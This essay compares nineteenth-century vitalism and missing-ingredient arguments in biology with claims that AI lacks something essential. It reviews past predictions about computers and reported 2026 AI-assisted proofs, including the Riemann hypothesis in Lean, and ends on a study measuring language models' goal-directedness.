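Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the mind is too complex to model resembles older arguments in biology. Well into the twentieth century, some biologists and chemists defended vitalism, the view that ordinary physics and chemistry could never account for what living things do, because living things contain, or are governed by, something more. Biologists abandoned vitalism long ago, and the word is now mostly an insult. Bohang Chen, in a chapter of Donohue and Wolfe's *Vitalism and Its Legacy in Twentieth Century Life Sciences and Philosophy* (2023), notes that philosophers of biology still use it to dismiss rivals. Anyone who argues that machines lack something living things have can expect to be dismissed as a vitalist too.

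Using "vitalist" as an insult is a little unfair to the vitalists. They were often right that the existing explanations failed, though usually wrong about what was missing.

### Vital forces and Wöhler's urea

Many vitalists thought the missing ingredient was a further force of nature, not a spirit. Bechtel and Richardson (1998), in *Vitalism*, describe how the French anatomist Xavier Bichat divided the body into 21 kinds of tissue and explained each by its power to sense and contract. Bichat thought God had given these powers to living matter, much as God had given gravity to all matter. His evidence was that a living body maintains itself against physical and chemical processes that would otherwise destroy it. The chemist Justus Liebig analysed digestion as a series of chemical reactions, but thought that something had to regulate them. In 1842 he proposed a vital force that matter shows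 only when its particles are arranged in a certain way.

According to a popular story, vitalism had already died in 1828, when the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, by heating a salt that chemists counted as inorganic. The historian Peter Ramberg reported in 2000 that about 90% of chemistry textbooks repeated some version of this story.

Vitalism outlasted Wöhler's synthesis of urea in 1828. Liebig was Wöhler's friend and knew about the synthesis, yet he proposed his vital force fourteen years later. Louis Pasteur was calling fermentation a vital act thirty years after the synthesis, and the embryologist Hans Driesch became a vitalist in 1899. Even before the synthesis, the work of John Dalton and Jacob Berzelius had persuaded most chemists that living and non-living matter obey the same chemical laws.

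The synthesis also proved less than the story implies. It refuted the claim that only a living body can make urea, but someone could accept this result and still think that a vital force regulates growth. Berzelius, for example, denied that the chemistry of the body involved any special force, yet suggested one to explain how an embryo takes shape.

### Fermentation

When yeast ferments sugar, the sugar breaks down into alcohol and carbon dioxide:

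C₆H₁₂O₆ → 2 C₂H₅OH + 2 CO₂

Chemists in the early nineteenth century did not know what yeast did in fermentation. In the 1830s three researchers, including the physiologist Theodor Schwann, independently reported that yeast consists of living cells and that fermentation results from their activity.

The leading chemists ridiculed the idea that living yeast causes fermentation. Berzelius called it a scientific-poetic fiction, as the chemist Eduard Buchner (1907) recalled in *Cell-free fermentation*, his Nobel lecture. Liebig and Wöhler published a satire in which a very good microscope showed yeast creatures swallowing sugar and excreting alcohol. Chemists had just begun to explain the body's processes chemically, and the idea seemed to turn a simple chemical process back into an act of life. Liebig's own theory was that yeast is a decaying substance whose decay spreads to any sugar it touches.

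Pasteur showed in experiments over more than a decade that Liebig was wrong and that sugar fermented only when living yeast was present. He concluded that fermentation was a vital act, but wrote of its cause, "I confess that I am completely in the dark about it." He considered whether yeast might make a substance that acts on sugar as pepsin in the stomach acts on meat, and neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

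In 1858 Moritz Traube, a chemist in Berlin, proposed that fermentation was caused by what we would now call an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. But nobody could get it out of the yeast cells. In 1846 Lüdersdorff had crushed yeast with a glass roller, taking an hour for each gram, and added sugar to the pulp. It gave off "not one single bubble of gas". Pasteur and several others also tried to extract an enzyme and failed. In 1890 there was therefore good reason to think that fermentation needed a living cell.

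In *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (1897), Buchner reported a faster way of breaking the cells open. He ground a kilogram of yeast with a kilogram of quartz sand and some diatomaceous earth, wrapped the paste in cloth and squeezed it in a hydraulic press. This gave half a litre of clear yellow juice. When he added sugar solution, carbon dioxide started bubbling up within about an hour and continued for days.

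To rule out the possibility that living yeast remained in the juice, Buchner passed it through a filter fine enough to hold back every cell. The juice still fermented sugar, and it also did so in the presence of chloroform. Later experiments gave evidence against the possibility that living fragments of cells were responsible. Toluene stopped live yeast from fermenting but not the juice, and the juice still worked after being dried to a powder and dissolved again. Buchner concluded that fermentation does not require "an apparatus as complicated as the yeast cell". He named the active substance zymase, which later turned out to be about a dozen enzymes, each responsible for one step of fermentation.

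Whether Pasteur was right depends on what "fermentation requires living cells" means. If it means that in nature only living cells make the enzymes, he was right and Liebig's decay theory was wrong. If it means that the cells must be alive while the sugar breaks down, Buchner refuted it. Buchner himself divided the credit, writing that "neither the physiologists nor the chemists can be considered the victors."

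The chemists' mistake is more instructive for people who dislike missing-ingredient arguments. They were right that fermentation is chemistry, but they rejected a true observation, that yeast is alive, because it sounded like vitalism.

### Half an embryo or a whole one

Embryos were harder to explain. A fertilized egg divides into two cells, then four, then eight, and the cells somehow come to form skin, gut and nerves in the right places. The German anatomist Wilhelm Roux thought that each division splits the hereditary material unequally, so that each cell receives only the instructions for its own part of the body. The embryo would then develop like a mosaic, each piece following its own instructions.

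In 1888 Roux published a test of his theory. He took two-cell frog embryos and killed one cell in each with a hot needle. In about a fifth of cases the other cell kept developing and formed half an embryo, as his theory predicted.

In 1891 Driesch did what looked like the same experiment with sea urchins. He shook two-cell embryos in water until the cells separated. By evening the cells had developed into apparent half-embryos, as he had expected. The next morning he found complete swimming larvae, half the normal size. If the first division had given each cell only half the instructions, neither could have made a whole animal.

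Part of the difference came from the method. Roux had left the dead cell attached to the living one, and experimenters later found that an amphibian cell separated from its neighbour could also form a whole embryo. Roux saved his theory by supposing that every cell also carries a reserve set of instructions, used only after injury. Driesch rightly replied that the theory had become a pyramid standing on its point, with auxiliary hypotheses piled on a guess.

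Before he became a vitalist, Driesch proposed a mechanical theory in 1894, as Ghyslain Bolduc recounts in Donohue and Wolfe's collection. In this theory, every cell nucleus has all the instructions, and chemical signals from particular places in the embryo determine which ones a cell uses. A cell begins to specialize once it has received enough of a signal.

Driesch then cut older sea urchin embryos in two across the middle. Each half replaced what it had lost and grew a smaller gut with all its sections in proportion. The theory relied on signals from both poles of the embryo, but each half had only one pole. Driesch could not see how a machine could reset itself like this, and in 1899 he gave up looking for a mechanical explanation.

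He summed up the problem in a formula:

fate of a cell = f(l, s, E)

Here l is the cell's position, s is the size of the whole embryo, and E is whatever produces the right outcome in every case. Driesch argued that E could not be a machine. If any large enough piece of the embryo can form the whole, then each piece must contain the complete machine, and the same cell must be able to serve as a different part of the machine in each piece. Driesch thought no machine could be cut up this way and still work. He therefore identified E with an *entelechy*, a non-physical agent that guides matter towards the finished form.

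Driesch's argument is weak where it moves from "no machine I can think of" to "no machine". The American biologist Edwin Conklin made roughly this objection in 1929, when he asked whether a possible machine meant only one that Driesch had in mind.

Later biologists found a physical answer, and it resembled the theory Driesch had abandoned. In the 1920s Hilde Mangold, working with Hans Spemann, moved a small piece of tissue from one newt embryo to another. The transplanted tissue caused the tissue around it to form a second embryo. So the organizing influence was located in a particular piece of tissue and could be moved with it.

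In 1969 Lewis Wolpert showed how a signal could also keep the proportions right. He imagined a row of cells that must always form a French flag, one third blue, one third white and one third red, however many cells there are. Suppose a chemical is at full strength at one end of the row and absent at the other, and falls steadily in between. At distance x along a row of length L, its concentration is

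c = 1 − x/L

Every cell follows the same rule, turning blue if c, the chemical's concentration relative to full strength, is above 2/3, red if it is below 1/3, and white otherwise. A row of 30 cells gives 10 of each colour. A row cut to 15 cells gives 5 of each, provided the chemical again runs from full strength to zero. The formula includes both position and size, as Driesch required, and his E has become a rule carried by every cell. Wolpert at one point suggested that E was the genetic program in each cell.

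The gradient model does not explain how a cut end becomes a new end of the gradient, and Wolpert later admitted that his original theory "tried to do too much". Driesch had also exaggerated how interchangeable the cells are. But biologists have found real gradients of this kind. In fruit fly embryos, for example, a protein called Bicoid is most concentrated at the head end and helps determine which genes are active along the body.

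Bolduc concludes that entelechy itself led to no discoveries, because nobody could measure or locate it. But Driesch's precise statement of the problem was useful, and embryologists including Spemann and Wolpert worked on it for decades.

### Hopkins's rats

Sometimes an ingredient really was missing. Nineteenth-century chemists found that food must supply protein, fat, carbohydrate and mineral salts, as Carpenter explains in *The Nobel Prize and the discovery of vitamins*. If the list was complete, an animal should thrive on a mixture of these nutrients in pure form.

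In 1881 Nikolai Lunin, a student in Basel, fed some mice on whole milk and others on an artificial mixture of proteins, fats, carbohydrates and salts. The mice on milk developed normally and the others died. According to Hektoen International's *Liver, lime, and vitamins* (2024), he concluded that milk must contain small amounts of unknown substances essential to life.

This was a missing-ingredient argument, and a sceptic could have objected that the mice might have eaten too little because the artificial food tasted bad, or that purifying the protein might have damaged it. Hopkins designed the experiments in *Feeding Experiments Illustrating the Importance of Accessory Factors in Normal Dietaries* (1912) to answer such objections.

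Frederick Gowland Hopkins, a biochemist at Cambridge, gave young rats a diet of purified milk protein, starch, sugar, lard and salts. In one experiment he divided 16 males into two groups of eight with the same average weight. One group ate only the purified diet, while each rat in the other also received 3 cubic centimetres of milk a day, less than a teaspoonful. The rats given milk kept growing, but the others soon stopped. On day 18 Hopkins switched the milk to the other group. The rats now getting milk started growing again, and growth soon tailed off in the rats that no longer got it.

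The milk solids made up 4% or less of what the rats ate, too little to matter as ordinary food. Hopkins also weighed the food and found that rats on the purified diet stopped growing while they were still eating more than enough to grow. He gave the milk separately, before the main meal, so it could not have made the rest of the food taste better. Milk extracts had a similar effect even after he removed the protein and salts, which ruled out the most obvious known ingredients.

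Hopkins did not say what the substance was, or whether there was only one, but other researchers soon guessed. Casimir Funk coined the name "vitamine", from "vital amine", but many of the substances turned out not to be amines, and the final "e" disappeared. Hektoen International recounts that two chemists crystallized the vitamin that prevents beriberi in 1926, and that another had synthesized it by 1936. This vitamin was essential to life, but it was an ordinary chemical that a laboratory could make.

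### Blending inheritance

Charles Darwin's theory of evolution had a different sort of gap. Natural selection requires inherited differences, but most naturalists of Darwin's time assumed that offspring are a blend of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would destroy the differences. Suppose one deer is born able to run 8% faster than the rest. It mates with an ordinary deer, and their young are 4% faster. If their descendants also mate with ordinary deer, the advantage falls to 2%, then 1%, and has almost gone before selection can spread it.

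The problem affects the whole population, not only rare individuals. Let X and Y be the amounts by which two parents differ from the average, each with variance V (a measure of how spread out the population is). If parents pair at random and the child is exactly midway between them, the variance among the children is

Var((X + Y)/2) = V/4 + V/4 = V/2

Under blending inheritance, half of the variation disappears in every generation, so less than a thousandth is left after ten. Darwin's theory could not work unless something replaced the variation very quickly, and he had no good answer to this problem.

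Gregor Mendel had published one the year before, but hardly anyone noticed it until 1900. He crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones, and all the offspring had round seeds. When he bred from these, he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one, and none in between. The factor for wrinkled seeds had passed through a generation unseen and unchanged. We now call such factors genes. Because they do not blend, inheritance alone does not remove variation, and a rare useful gene can spread.

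Fleeming Jenkin was right that Darwin's theory lacked a workable account of inheritance. But plants and animals had genes all along, so only the theory was incomplete. Similarly, our inability to explain how a neural network arrives at a plan doesn't show that the network lacks anything.

### Adding the ingredient back

Neither Hopkins nor Driesch knew what the missing ingredient was, but Hopkins succeeded because he could test its effect. He could take milk out of the rats' diet and put it back, and the result depended on whether they had it. Driesch could not run a similar test because nobody could remove entelechy from an embryo or return it.

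An add-it-back test removes a suspected ingredient from a working system and then restores it. If the function disappears and then returns, with everything else held constant, the ingredient was probably what mattered. Arthur Harden and William Young did this with Buchner's yeast juice, using a gelatine filter to split it into two parts. Neither part fermented sugar alone, but the two together did. This showed that zymase needs a helper, which they called a co-enzyme. Physiologists have used the method many times since. Removing a dog's pancreas gives it diabetes, for example, and in 1921 Frederick Banting and Charles Best found that pancreatic extract lowered the dog's blood sugar.

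The last step matters because removing something often does other damage. Fermentation stopped when Lüdersdorff ground up the cells, but this did not show that it needs intact cells, because his slow grinding had presumably ruined the enzymes too. Roux killed one cell of the frog embryo but left it in place, and the dead cell affected the result.

A successful test can show that adding something works without showing which part of it is responsible. Pasteur's claim about living yeast would have passed, since sugar solution does not ferment without yeast and starts to ferment when yeast is added. This would have shown that yeast contains what is needed, but not whether the life of the cell or some chemical inside it caused fermentation. Milk is also a mixture, and researchers spent years separating it and other foods to find the vitamins. Likewise, if a language model improved after engineers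 gave it a robot body, the cause might be the body or just the extra data that came with it.

Bechtel and Richardson rightly reject the charge that vitalists avoided tests, pointing out that Pasteur and Driesch were accomplished experimenters. Their experiments were good at refuting other people's theories, but Driesch had no experiment that could have supported his own.

The test also needs an observable result, such as gas, growth or blood sugar, so it suits claims about capability. A critic who says that a machine lacks real understanding no matter what it does has not named a function whose return anyone could observe.

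### How far the comparison with AI goes

Vitalists were wrong to think life needed a special ingredient, but there are several problems with inferring from this that people who think AI lacks one are probably wrong too.

Vitalists were explaining systems that everyone knew worked. Yeast ferments sugar and eggs turn into animals, so yeast and eggs must have whatever these processes require, and the only question was what that is. Critics of AI are instead predicting what AI systems will not do, and nothing guarantees that these systems have what they would need. Buchner showed that fermentation is chemistry, but this did not mean that any particular mixture of chemicals would ferment sugar. Similarly, general agency may be entirely physical, as most critics of AI accept, and today's language models may still lack part of what it requires.

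Hopkins's purified diet is a better comparison in this respect. Chemists assembled it from a list of what they believed food contains, and it failed because the list was incomplete. In an earlier, human case, a French doctor tested Liebig's artificial infant food on four newborn babies in 1867, and all four died. *They Perished in the Cause of Science* (Lieffers, 2024) describes the argument that followed, which involved medical ethics and national rivalry as well as science. The deaths do not establish that the food lacked a nutrient, but both cases show that people can be right to reject vital forces and still leave something out when they try to replace a natural product.

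Unlike the purified diet, which visibly failed within weeks, agents built on language models have kept improving at many of the tasks that critics said they could not do. This difference favours the AI developers, because a critic has to say which failure will remain. Past predictions about computers are a closer parallel than anything in nineteenth-century biology.

People also remember a biased sample of cases. Vitalism is famous because it was wrong, but when a missing-ingredient argument turns out to be right, textbooks record the ingredient as a fact about nutrition or hormones, and people forget the argument. Suppose scientists had made 100 such arguments and half were correct. If writers retold 20 of the failures as warnings and only 5 of the successes, readers would see a failure rate of 80% instead of 50%. Nobody knows the actual failure rate, and it can't be estimated from a handful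 of famous cases.

The history is also weak evidence against critics who never believed in a special force. Many biologists think organisms differ from other things in how their parts are organized. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whom Donohue and Wolfe quote, observed in 1961 that many leading biologists saw no merit in vitalism but also doubted that biology was just a chapter of physics. Jaeger's argument about self-production belongs to this tradition. He keeps Bichat's observation that living things maintain themselves but not the vital properties Bichat used to explain it, so the absence of a vital force does not refute him.

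Buchner's yeast juice is a more useful test of that kind of argument, because it separated one function from the organization of the cell. The juice fermented sugar without living yeast, although fermentation had seemed inseparable from the life of yeast. But it could not replace its enzymes as living yeast does. Other enzymes in the juice broke down the ones needed for fermentation, and after five days in a half-filled bottle a sample no longer fermented cane sugar. The juice could make alcohol, but a brewer who wanted a culture that would last for years still needed the cells.

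## How earlier arguments about machines turned out

Predictions about what computers cannot do date back to at least 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To discourage exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", but had "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

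Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us, writing, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, determine which opening move is best, but the people who wrote the rules did not know that move. Turing also proposed building machines that learn, and expected that their teachers would often not know what was going on inside them.

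By 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM had shown that a computer could learn to play draughts better than the person who programmed it. Samuel knew how to order the machine to learn, but not how to order it to make the winning moves. Lovelace's claim is true of Samuel's program only if ordering a machine to learn counts as ordering it to do whatever it learns.

### Dreyfus on rules, context and ambiguity

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965, when most AI programs followed explicit rules. He argued that people mostly don't think by following such rules. They recognise objects without knowing how, and they use context to understand ambiguous sentences.

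Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, gave an example of the difficulty in 1960. A child was looking for his toy box, and "the box was in the pen." Readers know this is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out.

Dreyfus noticed that AI research repeatedly went from early success and grand claims to unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He suggested that "the boundary may be near" and that researchers could now do "nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent." He thought they would eventually have to consider non-digital machines.

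Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call Dreyfus's criticisms "astoundingly prescient". He was right about the methods of the day, often for the right reasons, despite being an outsider who contradicted the experts. They think he erred by taking his predictions to extremes, and he did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. By 2014 digital computers could beat anyone at chess, produce understandable translations of most passages and win the wordplay-heavy quiz show Jeopardy!

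Developments since 2014 have strengthened both halves of this judgement. Language models handle Bar-Hillel's sentence and much subtler ambiguities without rules written for the purpose, which supports Dreyfus's view that hand-written rules were the wrong method. But the models run on digital computers, so he was wrong about what those machines could do. Someone who read him in 1965 would have been right to expect slow progress from the programs of the time, but not to give up on computers.

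### What Searle's paper implied about AI research

Searle's Chinese room puts no limit on what a machine can do, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

- Progress in understanding the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design better AI.
- Researchers who credit simple symbol-handling programs with understanding will not succeed with that approach.
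- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the functions of the mind.

They thought the predictions about philosophical progress and symbol-handling programs had come true, since the field had moved away from such programs. They thought it was too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components.

The move away from hand-written symbols supports Searle's doubts about programs that relied on them, but it is weak evidence that philosophical progress helped AI advance. Neural networks improved mainly through better training methods, more data and faster chips, and researchers didn't first have to settle what meaning is.

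The prediction about components looks wrong so far, since the leading systems run on ordinary digital chips. Any resemblance between neural networks and brains doesn't count in its favor, because Searle thought that even a program simulating every neuron in a brain would understand nothing. However, the prediction assumed that other things were equal, and developers have spent far more on digital systems than on any alternative.

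### Penrose on mathematical insight

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians have an insight no computer can have. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let F be a set of exact rules for proving statements, powerful enough for arithmetic and sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to

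G = "F cannot prove G"

If F proved G, then G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood. So F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

Penrose then supposed that a mathematician's reasoning consists of following some F. If she knows what F is and that it is sound, she can use Gödel's argument to see that G is true. But F cannot prove G, so her reasoning must go beyond F. Penrose concluded that mathematicians are not following any "knowably sound algorithm", and that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

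The argument also allows that mathematicians might follow an algorithm too complicated for them to know, or one that sometimes makes mistakes, as mathematicians do. Armstrong and colleagues find another hidden assumption in a similar argument that the philosopher John Lucas made in 1961. His argument requires that a real program behave like a perfect logical system that has already drawn every conclusion its rules allow. Turing had warned against much the same mistake. At most, Armstrong and colleagues could extract the testable prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, and it has not been a noticeable obstacle so far.

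Penrose also gave an example from chess. In one position, White could easily draw by leaving a wall of pawns alone, but the program Deep Thought, playing White, captured a rook with one of the pawns, which opened the wall and lost the game. Penrose took this as a sign that the program understood nothing, and it had certainly missed something a human beginner could see. Yet in 1997, three years after Penrose's book, Deep Thought's successor Deep Blue beat the world champion.

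### Predictions about language models

In a January 2022 podcast interview, LeCun described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this. He said that even a future language model, a "GPT-5000", was "never gonna learn about this."

GPT-4, released in March 2023, answered questions of this kind correctly. LeCun may have been right that few texts state the fact, but many imply it, such as stories about waiters carrying trays. Later models also handle versions with different objects, which suggests they aren't just repeating what they read in the interview. These answers don't show that a model could control a robot that pushes the table, so they don't refute LeCun's wider argument about physical work.

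Gary Marcus made more careful predictions in May 2022, when he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. They included working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen and converting arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus's prediction about proofs will probably fail. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude, working with an employee, had converted a new result in number theory into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That was one proof and not an arbitrary one, but AI has since produced far larger proofs in Lean. His prediction about the cook still looks reasonable. Because Marcus named tasks and a date, anyone can check each prediction separately.

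### The optimists' record

Optimists have made bad predictions too. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a "2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They would try to make machines that use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in one summer.

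Armstrong and colleagues judge that few predictions so plausible have turned out so wrong. The organisers were as expert as anyone could be, and their plan was detailed and sensible. Computers were already doing calculations that only very skilled people had managed before, and nobody yet knew that understanding English would be much harder. The IBM 701, one of the leading computers of the time, had about nine kilobytes of memory (73,728 bits).

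This verdict is a little harsh, since the proposal promised only an advance. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had a program, the Logic Theorist, that went on to prove 38 theorems from a famous logic textbook, arguably an advance. But the larger goals took many decades. Machines now use language well and solve many problems once reserved for people, though they learned to do so by training, without the precise description of intelligence the organisers thought necessary.

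Turing, Simon and Newell also gave dates, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| After five minutes of typed conversation, judges will mistake a computer for a person 30% of the time (Turing) | 1950 | About 2000 | In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
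| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | 1968 | 1996 at the earliest, when a program settled a question in algebra from the 1930s |
| Machines will be able to do any work a man can do (Simon) | 1965 | 1985 | Not yet |
| AI will outperform radiologists (Hinton) | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | AI is good at some of the work, but hospitals still train radiologists |

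Simon made his forecast about all human work in the same year that Dreyfus suggested the boundary was near.

Armstrong and colleagues also looked at 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' dates varied about as much as non-experts'.

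The inventor Ray Kurzweil did better with shorter-term and more specific forecasts. In 1999 he published predictions about 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were "unclassifiable". Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for such specific predictions. In his own review, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108.

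The records of sceptics and optimists are hard to compare fairly. Nobody can confirm that computers will never do something, but a single counterexample can refute the claim. An optimist's forecast can miss its date and still seem wise thirty years later. The delay still matters, because anyone who had planned in 1958 for a computer to become chess champion by 1968 would have wasted a great deal of money, even though the goal was achievable.

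### The mathematical results of 2026

Armstrong and colleagues distinguish problems that need only hard work from problems that need insight, meaning new and unexpected ideas. People can often estimate how long hard work will take, but not when an insight will come. They ask, for example, how anyone could predict when the Riemann hypothesis will be solved. They argue that if building human-level AI is similarly difficult, forecasts of its date need much wider margins of error.

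The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread, so a proof would give the best possible bound on the error in estimates of how many primes there are below a given number.

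AI was also first to solve another famous problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution on 8 September 2026. The proof shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes on it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists this result among theorems with formal proofs, which a computer has checked down to the basic rules of logic. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on a rival proof, called the event "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment".

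Few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to follow so soon. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved". In October, an AI proved a weaker version, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Around the same time, the mathematician Terence Tao speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the full hypothesis might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters saw only a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026).

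On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written programs had checked the proof itself. Five days later a team at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version also passed all the checks.

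Armstrong and colleagues were right that nobody could predict when AI would come. They were warning mainly against confident forecasts that it would come soon, but in this case the people who expected a long wait were badly wrong.

### What the proofs leave of the argument from originality

Lovelace's claim that a machine cannot anticipate mathematical truths fairly described Babbage's engine, but it is now false as a claim about what computers in general can do. Nobody knew the steps of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody could have ordered a machine to carry them out.

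A critic can say that originality means inventing new concepts, not proving new theorems. In March 2026 Tao said that solving a problem like this would almost certainly take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The neuroscientist Tony Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. Its breadth sets it apart. Zador used software to sort the steps of five large proofs into 35 fields of mathematics, and the Riemann proof covered the most fields, about 12. In 29% of cases where one step used another, the two steps came from different fields. The sorting was rough and Zador is not a mathematician, but the result fits Tao's idea of a new connection better than a new type of mathematics.

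Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. The comparison can mislead if it suggests that Claude tried every possible argument. As with plans, there are far too many for that, so success must depend mostly on choosing which ones to pursue. Human mathematicians face the same choice, and people usually call it insight when they choose well. The proofs don't show that AI can create a theory as new as calculus once was, but very few mathematicians have done that either, so general agency cannot require it.

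Another reply is that the originality came from Alpöge. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. This is a good reason not to treat the proof as evidence of what an AI agent can do alone, although Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). This reply is weaker for the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

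The strict form of Penrose's argument survives, because Gödel's theorem is about statements that a given set of rules cannot prove, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out to follow from Lean's three standard axioms. But if finding very hard proofs required non-computable insight, one would expect computers to be much worse at it than people, and they no longer are. Checking proofs by computer also casts doubt on Penrose's picture of mathematicians. Two of the checking programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, but that proof assumes set theory. Mathematicians trust set theory because it has worked for a century, and they cannot prove it consistent without assuming something stronger.

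In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. By that definition, the Lean code was not a proof when Alpöge released it. Human understanding is certainly far behind the code. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. But De Toffoli and Duede's claim is a constitutive one about what counts as a proof, and the theorem is equally true either way.

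In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks we will remember this as the moment when AI overtook people in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. But work that may be the hardest for people need not be hard for machines, and the Dartmouth organisers went wrong by assuming otherwise. Williams suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that AI might still struggle to plan a wedding, which a computer cannot check the way it checks a proof. The arguments about physical work, slow feedback and lasting learning are therefore about as strong as they were before the proofs.

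## Does the missing property limit behaviour or only the name we give it?

A critic and a developer can agree that a language model has no body, no stake in its own survival and no goals that it set for itself. The critic may still expect it to fail at some kinds of work because of this, while the developer expects it to do that work even if people still disagree about what to call it.

### From "not a real agent" to "will not perform"

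Learning that someone is "not a real surgeon" is a reason to expect bad operations only if he lacks something that operating well depends on. If he never trained, his patients are in danger, but if he trained abroad and only lacks a local licence, he may operate as well as anyone on the hospital's staff.

Arguments about AI often fail to show that the missing property limits behaviour. Jaeger, for example, makes setting one's own goals part of the definition of general intelligence. If algorithms cannot do that, they lack general intelligence however well they perform, and he grants that they may outdo people at particular tasks. But he also advises people to concentrate on the dangers of narrow AI because general AI is so unlikely. That advice is sound only if systems without goals of their own will also perform narrowly, which does not follow from his definition.

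The argument also needs the premise that only a system with goals of its own can do certain kinds of work well, because only such a system has something to guide it when its instructions don't say what to do. If that is true, a machine should lose track of its task when something goes wrong, miss necessary steps that nobody mentioned, and do badly when the instructions leave a lot unsaid, all of which researchers can test.

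### Keeping to a goal

An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this measure:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the agent's average score, R₀ is the average score from acting at random, and R* is the score it would get by using its abilities fully. Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm, and its towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is ½. An agent with poor abilities can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it uses them fully.

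To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately, such as measuring a single block, and simulated how well a model with those skills could do. They ran eight models 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. In one task, building two towers of nearly equal height, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

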